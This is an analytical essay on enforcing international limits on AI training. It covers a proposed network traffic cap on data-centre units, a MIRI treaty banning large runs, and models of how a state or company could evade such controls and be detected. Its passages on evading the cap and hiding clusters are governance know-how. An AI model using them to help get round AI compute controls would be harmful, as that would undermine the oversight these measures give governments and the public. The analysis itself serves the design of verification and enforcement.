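Under the proposal, an operator divides its data centre into units, each just large enough to run an existing model for customers. The example unit is a rack of 72 Nvidia GB200 chips. It can hold a model of about 6 trillion parameters, the size Lucid Computing's engineers assume for Anthropic's Claude Fable. A device at the edge of each unit caps traffic in and out, and a router assigns customers' requests to units at random, which makes it harder for units to work together.

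Honest operators would hardly notice the cap, but training a model ten times larger needs far more traffic because the model doesn't fit in one unit. The engineers estimate that a single copy of a 60-trillion-parameter model, with the working data needed for training, would fill the memory of 36 to 71 units. Those units would have to exchange data throughout the run, and the cap would make them wait for it.

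The recommended cap is 1 gigabit per second for each unit, averaged over a minute. That is at least twice the traffic the engineers calculate for a fully busy unit handling the most demanding mix of requests, many of which contain images. Units that handle only text would need about a tenth as much.

Inspectors would measure only the amount of traffic, so they wouldn't need to see the model or customers' messages. The main alternative is recomputation, in which trusted machines repeat some of the data centre's work to check that the results match. Lucid Computing accepts that recomputation can give stronger guarantees, but both sides would first have to trust those machines with the model and customers' data. The company therefore offers its own design as a first step that countries could take sooner.

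The design would place some burdens on honest operators, who would have to accept cameras, sealed equipment and spot inspections. Their units could do nothing except answer requests, so a model that needs to search the web or run code would have to use machines outside the unit. Lucid Computing expects ordinary services to need only modest re-engineering to accommodate this, but researchers who test and adjust models interactively to need much more.

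### The inefficiency multiple

Lucid Computing calls the penalty factor k the "inefficiency multiple". A developer can read k as the factor by which training slows with the same number of units, or as the factor by which the developer must increase the number of units to meet the same deadline.

When traffic sets the pace of the run, the multiple is

k = traffic the run needs at full speed ÷ traffic the cap allows

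A cap ten times looser therefore divides k by ten. For the 60-trillion-parameter model under the recommended cap, Lucid Computing gives a lower bound for k of about 350 and central estimates between 1,000 and 10,000.

The engineers apply these multiples to a reference run of about 10^27 FLOP, roughly twice the compute used to train Grok 4. Without a cap, 440 units, or about 32,000 chips, would complete the run in three months. The table shows the results if the developer compensates for the cap entirely by training longer or entirely by using more chips. The costs are the same in both cases and use Lucid Computing's illustrative price of $2 to $4 per chip-hour.

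| Cap per unit | k | Time on 32,000 chips | Chips needed to finish in 3 months | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 3 months | 32,000 | $0.14–0.28 billion |
| 10 gigabits per second | 35 | almost 9 years | 1.1 million | $5–10 billion |
| 1 gigabit per second, lower bound | 350 | about 87 years | 11 million | $49–97 billion |
| 1 gigabit per second, low central estimate | 1,000 | 250 years | 32 million | $140–280 billion |

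### At 350x, neither payment is realistic

No developer would wait 87 years for a model. In an open race, the best length for a training run is about 4.5 to 8.6 months, so waiting alone could offset a multiple of three at most.

A developer also could not find 11 million GB200 chips. Each is worth about 2.5 H100s by peak speed in 8-bit arithmetic, the measure Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* uses to compare chips, so 11 million of them equal about 28 million H100s. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates that Google owned the equivalent of around 5 million H100s, or roughly a quarter of the world's total. All the AI chips in the world were therefore equivalent to about 20 million H100s, fewer than the developer would need.

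The world has more chips now, but if the stock has grown 2.5-fold in a year, in line with chip sales, the run would still use more than half of it.

A developer could also accept both a longer run and a higher compute cost. In Lucid Computing's example, with a multiple of 370, a run on 10,000 units, or 720,000 chips, takes about four years and uses chip time worth $50 billion to $100 billion. The engineers describe this fleet as several times larger than the biggest known clusters that have trained a single model. Data centres are catching up, however. According to Sherwood News' *Clash of the titans*, Elon Musk has said that xAI's Colossus II will use 550,000 chips. Even with enough chips, four years is far too long for a developer trying to compete, because labs replace their best models within months.

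The developer could instead stop after three months and accept a weaker model. At 350x, 32,000 chips would deliver about 3 × 10^24 FLOP in that time, slightly less than DeepSeek used for V3 in 2024. That model would probably be worse than V3, because the developer would have spread about the same compute over a model many times larger.

### At 35x, a large operator might afford the chips

With a cap ten times looser, the three-month run needs 1.1 million GB200s, equal to about 2.8 million H100s. No AI lab had that much computing power at the end of 2025. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI was using the equivalent of 1.74 million H100s for all its work, Google DeepMind 1.58 million and Anthropic 1.19 million. But Google as a whole owned enough. OpenAI planned to roughly triple its spending on compute in 2026, to about $50 billion. If OpenAI's computing power also tripled, the run would occupy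 a little over half of it.

Some companies already run more than a million AI chips. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales Documentation* estimates that two data centres built by Amazon and Anthropic held 1.3 million of Amazon's Trainium2 chips in January 2026, although a Trainium2 is much slower than a GB200.

The chip time would cost $5 billion to $10 billion, or 10 to 20 percent of OpenAI's planned spending on compute for the year. A company that diverted so many chips would also have to turn away customers or stop much of its research. A very large operator might accept these losses to get a model that nobody else was allowed to build, but it would not wait almost nine years for it.

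At 35x, a developer could also realistically evade the limit by combining extra compute with some delay. The fleet of 720,000 chips that needs four years in Lucid Computing's example would finish in less than five months. That fleet has about as much computing power as everything OpenAI used at the end of 2025.

A Chinese developer would find a 35x cost much harder to afford. Even counting smuggled chips, all of China had the equivalent of about 2 million H100s at the end of 2025, fewer than the three-month run needs. The same cap could therefore rule out a quick run in China while the richest American companies could still pay the higher cost.

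Chip supply is also growing. If the world's computing power keeps growing 2.5-fold a year, it will rise tenfold in about two and a half years. At that point, 11 million chips would be as large a share of the world's supply as 1.1 million are today, and a multiple of 350 would deter a chip buyer only about as much as 35 does now. The size of the largest AI data centre is growing even faster. Epoch AI finds that the record has doubled every seven months since August 2024, and lists one planned site that could reach the equivalent of 3.5 million H100s in November 2027. A developer that kept its original 32,000 chips would still need 87 years.

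### MIRI's experiment with four chips

The best experimental evidence for such a cap comes from Sarbakysh and Moskvin. Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies risks from advanced AI, supervised them. They connected two machines, each with two A100 chips, using an ordinary network cable and recorded the traffic between them while the chips trained or served models.

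For training, they used an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and a smaller mixture-of-experts model. For serving, they ran one model that answered questions in text, one that generated images and one that generated five-second videos. Images and videos are much larger than text and might have exceeded a limit meant for chatbots.

| Workload | Traffic between the machines |
|---|---|
| Training, both models | 2 to 3 gigabytes per second |
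| Serving text | about 10 kilobytes per second |
| Serving images | peaks of about 700 kilobytes per second |
| Serving video | less than images, with longer gaps |
| Proposed limit | 1 megabyte per second |

All three services stayed below the proposed limit, and ordinary training exceeded it by a factor of 2,000 to 3,000. A run that had to send the same data under the limit would take about that many times as long. Sarbakysh and Moskvin also trained a model by a published method that needs much less communication, but their monitor still flagged the run.

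Their limit of half a megabyte per second for each chip is stricter than Lucid Computing's, which works out to 1.7 megabytes. The ordinary training runs imply a multiple within Lucid Computing's central range, but this is weak support because the experiment used far smaller models and only four chips.

Sarbakysh and Moskvin find a similar contrast for a larger model, DeepSeek-R1, which has 671 billion parameters. They estimate that each group of machines would need to exchange about 10^11 bytes per second in training and about 10^6 in serving. They describe these figures as imprecise, but even a hundredfold error would leave a large gap.

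They list as a weakness of network limits that a developer could accept the slowdown and train for longer. They don't consider this a major concern because a reasonable limit would slow training by perhaps a hundredfold. Lucid Computing's reference run would then take 25 years on the original chips. Making up for the slowdown with more chips instead would take 3.2 million, which is closer to being within reach of the largest companies.

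The experiment also shows why operators might ask for a higher limit. Image generation came within a third of the limit at only one request every two seconds, and loading a model onto the chips exceeded it. Sarbakysh and Moskvin suggest allowing rare bursts or sending models through a trusted server. They also propose letting an operator negotiate a higher limit if it can show an unusual need for traffic. Raising the limit weakens the penalty, however, because each tenfold increase cuts the training-cost multiple to a tenth.

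### How reliable the estimate of 350x is

Lucid Computing has a commercial interest in the answer. *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*, by Amodo, an engineering firm in the same field, describes Lucid Computing as a startup whose research arm develops verification methods. The numbers in the design brief come from an appendix that Lucid Computing generated with an AI model, Claude. Readers can check the calculations, and most of the doubtful assumptions favour the evader, such as the assumption that its machines never break down. However, the appendix and the main text don't fully agree.

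The main text gives a lower bound of 350 for the multiple, while the appendix's main claim is only that it is at least 100. The lower figure allows for training methods that nobody has shown to work on models this large. If two such advances both worked, the estimate would fall to about 140, and the three-month run would need 4.4 million chips. A multiple of exactly 100 would match the slowdown that Sarbakysh and Moskvin mention.

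The appendix also appears to overstate the speed of the chips. It lists a peak of 720 quadrillion 8-bit operations per second for a 72-chip unit, which is Nvidia's figure for calculations in which half the numbers are zeros that the chip can skip. Ordinary training can't skip them, so its peak is half as high. At that speed, the run without a cap would need twice the chip-hours, and the multiple would fall from 350 to about 175.

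This correction hardly changes the number of chips or the time the evader needs. Under the cap, network traffic limits the speed of the run, so slower chips would just spend less time waiting. The run would still take about 87 years on 32,000 chips, or three months on 11 million. The multiple depends on how fast the hardware would run without the cap, so the number of chips and years required is a better guide to whether the limit deters anyone.

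Better training methods could lower the multiple further. This risk is greatest if AI systems speed up the research, and *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training* finds no fundamental reason why bandwidth limits would hold in that case. A cap that is strong enough when a treaty begins may therefore need tightening later.

Nobody has yet built the complete design or tried to defeat it. Lucid Computing's *Building an adversarial testbed for AI verification in Europe* describes an 18-month project that will test parts of it, including the traffic cap and random routing, at a government-funded research institute. The institute will choose its attacks without showing Lucid Computing the plan, and the results will be public even if the system fails. This should reduce the effect of the company's commercial interest.

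However, the test system has only 16 H100s, less than a quarter of the chips in one proposed unit. It can show whether the equipment enforces a cap under attack, but not how much the cap would slow a model spread over dozens of units. Lucid Computing says that the system is not ready for a treaty and that extending it from two servers to a hundred thousand chips is an unsolved problem. David (in Somerville) (2026), in *Recent work on AI workload verification & how it differs from Plan A*, takes a similar view of the whole field. Without working tools, a treaty signed today would probably mean shutting data centres down until verification allowed them to reopen.

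The 350x estimate also applies only to a model ten times larger than today's. For a model twice as large, the multiple would be smaller, and Lucid Computing says it would have to be calculated again. The company makes no claim about models that fit within one unit, or about further training of existing models there, and leaves those cases to recomputation.

This is a large gap, because developers now get much of their progress from reinforcement learning on models they already have. Sarbakysh and Moskvin point out that reinforcement learning is mostly the same work as serving customers, plus a small amount of ordinary training, and they leave open whether a network limit would stop it. Lui (2026), in *Why we shouldn’t go all-in for inference-only verification*, cautions against relying mainly on checks that chips only serve permitted models. The alternative, checking that training itself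 stays within agreed limits, is harder, but it would let some training continue, and inspectors could apply it to work that a traffic cap doesn't slow.

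## A proposed treaty that slows everyone's progress

A traffic cap works only if someone has the right to install and check it. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), written for MIRI, proposes a treaty that would give inspectors this right. The treaty aims to stop anyone from building superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks, until researchers know how to do so safely, which could take decades. Scher and colleagues concede that governments don't yet have the political will to adopt it.

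The treaty would change how delay affects an evader in two ways. The frontier would move slowly, so a model finished late would lose little of its value. But a longer training run would give inspectors and intelligence services more time to find it.

### What the treaty would limit

The treaty would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP, which is about a third of the compute DeepSeek used for V3 and a five-hundredth of what Grok 4 took. A run between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site, and could use only methods on an approved list. Smaller runs would need no permission. Companies could keep serving the models they already have, but no further training run on those models could exceed 10^23 FLOP. A technical body could make exceptions for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars.

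Any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a declared facility that inspectors can enter. Governments would have 120 days to register these clusters and would then update the register at least every 90 days. They would give two weeks' notice before moving any AI chips, and inspectors would track new chips from the factory to the data centre.

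Limits on compute alone wouldn't be enough. If algorithms kept improving threefold a year, the clusters that inspectors have to watch would shrink just as fast. The treaty therefore also restricts research into more efficient training methods and better AI chips. To enforce this, officials would interview researchers, keep track of where they work and place auditors in some organisations. In a talk about an earlier draft, *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, Scher (2025) called verifying the research ban one of the plan's weak points.

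The United States and China would run the treaty together, and each could veto any decision. If a country tried to build superintelligence anyway, the others could impose sanctions, sabotage the project or, as a last resort, attack its data centres.

The treaty relies on delay as a deterrent. Scher and colleagues estimate that 100,000 H100s would reach the 10^24 FLOP cap in about three hours, 1,000 in 12 days, and 16 in two years. They would let clusters of up to 16 H100s go unregistered, partly because they consider a two-year run "somewhat impractical".

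### A best training length of 740 days

Rahman calculated how long an evader might train under this treaty, using Epoch AI's result that the best length is 1/g. The calculation assumes that hardware would improve by 6 percent a year, software by 50 percent, and that spending on AI would grow by 3 percent, in line with the wider economy. The continuous rates add up to

g = ln 1.06 + ln 1.50 + ln 1.03 = 0.058 + 0.405 + 0.030 = 0.493

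and 1/g is 2.03 years, or 740 days. In today's race, Rahman's rates give 4.5 months.

These rates are assumptions that Rahman settled on in correspondence with Scher and colleagues, who want to stop progress in algorithms and hardware altogether. Rahman considers a partial slowdown more realistic, but no country has restricted AI research in this way, so there is no data for estimating how much progress would continue.

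Software matters most because it accounts for 82 percent of g. The table uses Rahman's rates for hardware and spending and changes only the rate for software.

| Software improvement per year | g | Best length |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0.09 | 11.4 years |
| 20 percent | 0.27 | 3.7 years |
| 50 percent (Rahman's assumption) | 0.49 | 2.0 years |
| 100 percent | 0.78 | 15 months |
| threefold, as today | 1.19 | 10 months |

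If only hardware progress returned to its present rate, the best length would still be 16 months. A return to today's growth in budgets would cut it to seven months, but nobody could lawfully spend that money on large training runs. The best length therefore depends mainly on how well the research ban works, the part of the treaty that Scher finds hard to verify.

The 740-day result also weakens the case for the 16-chip line. A 16-chip cluster reaches the cap in 731 days. Scher and colleagues consider such a run somewhat impractical, but it is just short enough to be sensible by Rahman's calculation. If the research ban failed and software kept improving threefold a year, a two-year run would again be far too long, but the resulting model would also be more dangerous for the same compute.

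### Why waiting becomes cheap

Applying the formula for an evader with a fixed number of chips to the earlier example shows how much the treaty changes. In that example, a three-month run with k = 3 would have matched the frontier if there had been no technical limit.

| Length of run | Compute delivered | Share of frontier, today's race (g = 2.67) | Share of frontier, treaty (g = 0.49) |
|---|---|---|---|
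| 3 months (on time) | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| 9 months (whole plan) | 1.00 | 0.26 | 0.78 |
| 14 months | 1.56 | 0.13 | 0.99 |
| 24 months | 2.67 | 0.02 | 1.12 |

Delay alone is a weaker deterrent when the treaty slows other developers more. Under the treaty, completing the whole plan raises the evader's effective compute from 0.33 to 0.78 of the frontier's. The evader makes up for the whole penalty after a little over 14 months and is 12 percent ahead of the frontier after two years.

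A six-month delay reduces the evader's relative position by 22 percent under the treaty, compared with nearly three quarters in the open race. An evader with a three-month plan can fully offset a penalty factor of up to 3.4 by waiting under the treaty, but only up to 1.07 at today's pace.

A severe technical limit would still work. Lucid Computing gives k = 350 as the lower bound for its traffic cap. At that value, even an evader that chose the best run length would reach only about 1 percent of the frontier's effective compute. But the cap would slow only the chips whose traffic it limits, so it would not affect a cluster that inspectors have never found.

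Rahman's rates may overstate how fast the lawful frontier would move. The treaty would limit new models to 10^24 FLOP, and with software improving 50 percent a year, they would need about 15 years to match the effective compute of Grok 4. Developers also couldn't use new methods in larger approved runs until the treaty's technical body had added them to its list. So the best lawful models would mostly be those that existed when the treaty began. An evader would need to worry about g = 0.49 only if another evader was also using the new algorithms and chips.

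All this assumes nearly every country joins. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If only the United States and China paused, the next closest developer would probably need a couple of years. An evader in either country would then have a rival catching up again, which would make a two-year training run look much less attractive.

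### How the risk of discovery adds up

A longer run also gives inspectors more time to find it. Suppose that the chance of discovery is the same every month, at a rate m. The risk over D months is then

risk = 1 − e^(−mD)

No one knows the value of m, so the table shows results for three possible values. At m = 3 percent, an evader has a 9 percent risk of discovery over three months and a 51 percent risk over two years. The last column accounts for both discovery and the moving frontier.

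| Monthly chance (m) | Risk over 3 months | Risk over 9 months | Risk over 24 months | Best length under the treaty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 percent | 3% | 9% | 21% | 20 months |
| 3 percent | 9% | 24% | 51% | 14 months |
| 10 percent | 26% | 59% | 91% | 7 months |

The best length follows from the same reasoning as before. If discovery ends the run and leaves the evader with nothing, its expected share of the frontier is the share it would have on finishing, multiplied by the chance of getting that far. Both shrink exponentially with time, so their rates add, and the best length becomes

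L = 1 ÷ (g + 12m)

where 12m is the yearly rate of discovery. Discovery therefore has the same effect on the evader's choice as a faster frontier. At m = 3 percent, a 14-month run gives an expected share of 0.65, against 0.60 for nine months and 0.55 for two years.

m would have to be about 18 percent to make an evader as impatient as a lab in today's race, for which the best run length is 4.5 months. Inspectors would then find nearly nine in ten secret runs within a year.

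The formula leaves out punishment. A government that expected sanctions or an attack on its data centres would stop earlier than the table suggests, or would not start. The monthly chance also probably won't stay constant. It may be high while the evader is buying chips and fitting out a site, fall once the machines are running, and rise again as more people learn of the project.

### Whether a large run is easier to find than a long one

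An evader could shorten the run by using more chips, but a larger project is easier to notice. According to Rahman, intelligence work and rewards for informants are more effective against a long operation, while a faster operation needs more hardware, sites and money for the same total compute.

Which effect is stronger depends on how m grows with the number of chips. Suppose that m is proportional to N^a, where N is the number of chips. A run of fixed size needs a fixed number of chip-hours, so its length is proportional to 1/N, and the total exposure mD is proportional to

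N^a × 1/N = N^(a − 1)

If a is 1, the two effects cancel. If a is less than 1, a short run on many chips is safer for the evader, and if a is more than 1, a long run on few chips is safer. The table compares two ways of completing the example run with k = 3, assuming m is 3 percent for 100,000 chips.

| How m grows with the number of chips | 100,000 chips for 9 months | 300,000 chips for 3 months |
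|---|---|---|
| not at all (a = 0) | 24% | 9% |
| less than in proportion (a = 0.5) | 24% | 14% |
| in proportion (a = 1) | 24% | 24% |
| more than in proportion (a = 1.5) | 24% | 37% |

If m grows in proportion to size, a technical limit increases the risk of discovery whether the evader uses more chips or trains for more months. For the example run, the risk rises from 9 percent without the limit to 24 percent in both cases when k = 3.

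Some risks of detection depend only on the number of chips, because an evader acquires them once, however long it then uses them. A purchase of 300,000 missing chips leaves a bigger gap in sales records than one of 100,000, which favours smaller, longer runs. Staffing may favour larger, shorter runs, because one large data centre probably needs fewer people per chip than a small one. But if the evader adds more sites of the same size, the number of people who could report it grows roughly in proportion.

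Rahman expects that some evaders, including those training the most capable models, would train for close to the full 740 days. But the calculation of that limit leaves out the risk of discovery, and Rahman acknowledges that the treaty's enforcement would push evaders towards shorter runs. With m at 3 percent, the limit falls from 24 months to 14.

### What satellites and chip registers can find

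The physical evidence suggests that m jumps once a data centre reaches a certain size. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, reviewed eight proposals for international agreements and asked how small a site inspectors could still detect. They found that satellites can reliably detect data centres that draw more than 10 megawatts, enough for about 10,000 H100s. One image classifier missed only four data centres in its sample, all below 10 megawatts. Below that size, a data centre looks more and more like an ordinary commercial building.

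There would be few large data centres to check. Scher and Thiergart put the power draw of 100,000 H100s at about 130 megawatts, and cite an estimate that only around 500 data centres worldwide exceed 10 megawatts. But these figures describe sites that nobody is trying to hide. Koopmanschap and Barten judge that concealing 100,000 chips would be difficult, but they can't rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 chips. They note that the 10,000-chip figure rests on a single analysis and that intelligence agencies may be better at finding hidden sites.

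Around that size, the chance of discovery probably rises more than in proportion to the number of chips, which would favour using fewer chips for longer. A long run can also achieve a lot under the treaty's slow growth rates. Over 740 days, 10,000 chips would deliver about 82 percent of the chip-hours the example run needs without a limit.

Chip registers can track hardware regardless of what a building looks like from above. Epoch AI counted 20.2 million AI chips and could trace 15.7 million of them to the companies that owned them. Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could trace much of the rest, leaving on the order of a million chips unaccounted for. That is a rough upper bound on the size of the largest hidden cluster, and ten times the number of chips the example run uses.

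The AI Futures Project is more optimistic. In its own proposal for a deal between the United States and China, summarised in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, it estimates that the two governments could find 98.5 percent of existing chips by checking sales records and spotting large data centres. If they missed 1.5 percent of the 20.2 million, about 300,000 chips would be left. An evader could use those for the example run only if a single organisation had most of them.

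Both estimates concern chips that already exist. New chips are easier to track because few factories make them. Scher guesses that about three factories produce the main processors for nearly all AI chips. The hidden stock should therefore stop growing once the treaty begins, and an evader would struggle to add chips partway through a training run.

Registration would take time, however. Scher and colleagues expect governments to register clusters of more than 10,000 H100s on the first day, those above 1,000 by day 10 and those above 100 by day 100. Although the treaty's text requires all clusters to be registered within 120 days, they expect governments to reach the smallest only in the second year. A 16-chip cluster could be most of the way to the cap by then.

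### Inspections and informants

When a government suspects a hidden site, it can ask for a challenge inspection. The treaty requires the host country to open the site within 24 hours and allows up to 20 such inspections a year in each country. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) points out that evidence from one site may expose a whole network of them.

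The chance that inspections find a hidden cluster depends on how far intelligence services can narrow the search. If the cluster could be in any of 500 equally suspicious buildings, 20 random inspections a year would have a 4 percent annual chance of finding it, or about 0.3 percent a month. To reach m = 3 percent through inspections alone, intelligence services would have to narrow the list to about 66 buildings.

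The United States or China could also block an inspection on its own territory, because every member of the treaty's Executive Council must agree to an inspection, and the council at first has only those two members. A refusal would be a warning, and both countries would still gather their own intelligence, but the evader might gain weeks or months while the others decided how to respond.

As a precedent, Rahman cites the New START nuclear treaty, which allowed the United States and Russia to each carry out 18 inspections a year. However, those inspectors visited declared bases, and searching for undeclared data centres is harder.

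People who know about a secret training run may be the best source of evidence for it. The US National Academies conclude that the surest way to find hidden nuclear weapons and materials is through someone with inside knowledge. They mention Mordechai Vanunu, a technician who publicly described Israel's undeclared nuclear work, and high-level defectors from Iraq and North Korea. Although the United States guarded the Manhattan Project closely, the Soviet Union knew its outline through people who worked on it.

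The treaty would protect such informants from retaliation and offer them and their families asylum. Governments could also pay them. The US Securities and Exchange Commission gives people who report financial fraud 10 to 30 percent of the resulting penalty, and its programme has recovered billions of dollars. In 2026 the Senate passed a bill that would similarly reward people who report AI chip smuggling.

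Informants are likely to be more useful against companies than against governments. Rahman rates whistleblower programmes as highly effective against private evaders but weak against states, because a programme in one country can't easily reach people inside another government's secret project. MIRI is more confident, arguing that an operation spread over many sites would need so many technicians that its organisers could never trust all of them. The National Academies' examples show that people do defect from secretive governments, but not how soon they come forward.

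### How long secret weapons programmes lasted

Nuclear history gives a rough idea of how long a state can hide a large technical project. Israel began building its reactor at Dimona around 1958, and the United States had identified it by the end of 1960. Iraq kept a uranium enrichment programme secret for most of the 1980s, and inspectors uncovered its extent only after the Gulf War of 1991.

If secret projects last three years on average before someone finds them, the monthly chance of discovery, m, is about 2.8 percent. If they last ten years, m is about 0.8 percent, and a two-year training run has only an 18 percent chance of being discovered. Two cases are too few to show which average is closer to the truth, and any average based on known cases is too short if some programmes have never been discovered.

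Formal inspections had a mixed record. According to *Nuclear Arms Control Verification* (2023), the International Atomic Energy Agency's early safeguards focused on declared facilities and repeatedly missed undeclared ones. The weapons programmes that used these undeclared facilities all came to light or ended before they produced a weapon. Later, stronger verification systems have had no known major failures, but they faced at most a few serious attempts at cheating.

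The early failures did less harm than they might have because a nuclear weapon takes many years to develop. At m = 0.8 percent, the risk of discovery reaches 63 percent over ten years. An AI developer that already has its chips could finish in two years, so inspectors no better than those of the 1980s would probably be too late.

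## A modelled pause between two rival powers

Gan's paper estimates how late a country can discover a rival's secret AI programme and still respond in time, when the two have agreed to pause. The leader stops improving its models, and the follower officially does the same. If the follower continues in secret, the leader has to find out and restart before the follower overtakes it. A technical limit that slows the secret programme therefore delays the evader, as in the earlier cases, and also gives the leader longer to act.

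### Where the scenario comes from

Gan wanted to test Plan A, the AI Futures Project's proposal for a deal between the United States and China. The deal would delay superintelligence to 2040, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). In the plan's scenario, the two governments make the deal in 2029. They let AI improve under joint supervision until it matches the best human experts in 2035, then hold it at that level for five years.

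The pause in Gan's example starts earlier and is shorter. It lasts 36 months and begins when AI can automate the engineering work behind new AI models. At full speed, AI would need 18 months from that point to surpass human scientists in every field.

The 18 months, the follower's lag, its catch-up time and the overall risk of catastrophe come from the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of tentative proposals that its staff wrote in under a week in the summer of 2026. The staff estimated that the American lead was four to eight months and that China would need about a year to catch up if the United States halted. Gan uses a six-month lead and a 12-month catch-up time. Most of the other inputs, such as the growth rate of compute and the cost of monitoring, are Gan's own assumptions.

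The six months are close to the lag that Epoch AI and CAISI measured. The 12 months are a judgement, and other experts disagree with it. Scher and colleagues, in their treaty proposal for MIRI, thought the nearest Chinese company would need only around six months.

### How a follower catches a leader that has stopped

A follower six months behind needs 12 months to catch a leader that is standing still, because the follower learns less from the leader as the gap closes. The follower progresses through its own research and through what Gan calls diffusion, which is learning from the leader through published methods, distillation or theft. Diffusion is fast while the follower is far behind and slows as it catches up, because there is less left to copy.

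Let G be the capability gap when the leader stops, a the amount of capability the follower's own research adds each month, and d the share of the remaining gap that diffusion closes each month. The gap then shrinks at a monthly rate of a + d × gap, so after t months it is

gap = (G + a/d) × e^(−dt) − a/d

Setting this to zero gives the catch-up time:

T = (1/d) × ln(1 + dG/a)

The term dG/a is the ratio of the follower's progress from diffusion to its progress from its own research at the moment the leader stops. With a six-month lead and a 12-month catch-up time, this ratio is about 3.9, so diffusion initially supplies 80 percent of the follower's progress. Each month, diffusion closes about 13 percent of the remaining gap, and the follower's own research closes about 3 percent of the original gap.

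The follower closes about 69 percent of the gap in the first six months. The rest takes another six months because the follower has to work out more of it alone. At its initial pace, it would have caught up in six months.

This version assumes that the follower's own research runs at a constant speed. In the full model, research speeds up as chips accumulate and models improve. When fitted to the same two figures, the full model gives an initial share of diffusion of 81 percent. Nobody has measured this share, and the estimate depends heavily on the assumed lead. With the same catch-up time, the constant-speed version gives 94 percent for a four-month lead and 58 percent for an eight-month lead.

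### Why the window shrinks while both sides stand still

A pause stops research on more capable models, but both countries keep installing chips. Gan assumes compute doubles every six months. Research has diminishing returns, so its speed rises only with the square root of compute, which means it doubles every year.

A follower that starts cheating a year into the pause faces the same gap as on the first day, and diffusion is no faster, but its own research runs twice as fast. The time it needs to catch up falls from 12 months at the start of the pause to 8.61 months after one year and 5.74 months after two.

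The response window is the catch-up time minus the time the leader needs to restart after it learns of a secret programme. In the main example the leader restarts at once, so the window equals the catch-up time. The window shrinks during the pause, so a detection standard that is good enough on the first day can fail later. If inspectors take ten months to find a secret programme, they will be in time for one that begins at the start of the pause, but more than a month too late for one that begins a year into it.

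*Additional research for Plan A*, a follow-up post by the AI Futures Project, describes Tom Davidson's similar criticism that the project's plan piles up "dry tinder", meaning chips that could quickly go back to advancing AI if the agreement collapsed. One remedy in the post is to limit the chips themselves instead of relying mainly on limits to algorithms. At Gan's starting values, the catch-up time would stay at about 15 months throughout the pause if neither country added chips.

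### What each country will pay for monitoring

Gan gives each possible outcome a value to find out when both countries would still choose to cooperate. A country's survival is worth 1. Control over advanced AI is worth another 4 to a country that holds it alone, or 2 to each country if they share it equally. Developing AI subtracts 0.8 from a country's total, and pausing subtracts 0.2. The chance of a catastrophe rises with the number of countries that develop AI.

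| Outcome for one country | Chance of catastrophe | Payoff |
|---|---|---|
| It advances in secret and its rival never responds | 20% | 0.8 × (1 + 4) − 0.8 = 3.2 |
| Both pause | 10% | 0.9 × (1 + 2) − 0.2 = 2.5 |
| Both race | 40% | 0.6 × (1 + 2) − 0.8 = 1.0 |
| It pauses while its rival advances | 20% | 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 = 0.6 |

Both countries prefer a mutual pause to a race, but each would gain most by cheating undetected. If the leading country discovers the other's cheating in time, it ends its own pause, because a race is worth 1.0 to it and waiting is worth only 0.6. The country that cheated then also gets 1.0.

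Suppose that monitoring produces m findings a month on average, and that the window lasts w months. A cheat escapes discovery with probability e^(−mw), so cheating is worth 1.0 + 2.2 × e^(−mw) on average. Complying is worth 2.5. Cheating therefore doesn't pay as long as

m × w ≥ ln(2.2/1.5) = 0.383

Monitoring also costs money. In the example, each country pays 27m, where m is the number of findings a month, and gains 1.5 from a pause compared with a race. It will therefore refuse any agreement that needs more than 1.5/27, or 0.0556, findings a month. Dividing 0.383 by 0.0556 gives a critical window of 6.89 months. If the window is shorter, monitoring strong enough to deter the follower costs more than the pause is worth.

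| Month of the pause | Window (months) | Findings needed per month | Monitoring cost (at most 1.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 | 0.032 | 0.86 |
| 6 | 10.25 | 0.037 | 1.01 |
| 12 | 8.61 | 0.044 | 1.20 |
| 18 | 7.10 | 0.054 | 1.46 |
| 24 | 5.74 | 0.067 | 1.80 |

Voluntary cooperation ends at month 18.9, about halfway through the planned pause, when the window shrinks to 6.89 months. This date depends strongly on the cost of monitoring. At half the cost, a window of 3.45 months is enough, and cooperation lasts through month 31.8. After that, the scheduled restart comes before a country that cheated could catch up. At twice the cost, the countries would need a window of 13.79 months, which is longer than they have even on the first day, so they never reach an agreement.

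Cooperation also ends much sooner if the leader is slow to respond. If the leader needs one month to restart, cooperation ends at month 14.8, and if it needs two, at month 10.9. The two countries can prolong cooperation by committing to equal safety research and verifying it, because this makes the pause safer and so more valuable to both. In Gan's example, cooperation then lasts through month 25.5.

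The monitoring in this example is weak by most standards. On the first day, an average of one finding every 31 months is enough to deter cheating, even though a cheat would have a 68 percent chance of overtaking the leader undetected. The threat works because the countries value the pause and stand to lose a lot if they are caught. A government that wants to be fairly sure of stopping a breakout would need far more monitoring. Even the modest requirement may be hard to meet, because the more favourable of the two discovery rates from nuclear history, about 0.028 findings a month (one every 36 months), is slightly too low to deter a cheat on the first day.

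### What a compute penalty buys

Gan doesn't model a technical limit on training, but the formula makes it easy to add one. The figures that follow are an extension of the model, not results from the paper. If the follower needs k times the chip-hours for its research, it has in effect 1/k of the compute, and its own research slows by the square root of k. A fourfold penalty halves it. In the constant-speed version, the catch-up time becomes

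T = (1/d) × ln(1 + √k × dG/a)

and rises from 12 months to about 16.

| Penalty factor k | Speed of own research | Catch-up time, constant speed | Growth in chips that cancels the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 12.0 months | none |
| 3 | 58% | 15.5 months | 9.5 months |
| 4 | 50% | 16.4 months | 12 months |
| 10 | 32% | 19.5 months | 20 months |
| 350 | 5% | 32.5 months | 51 months |

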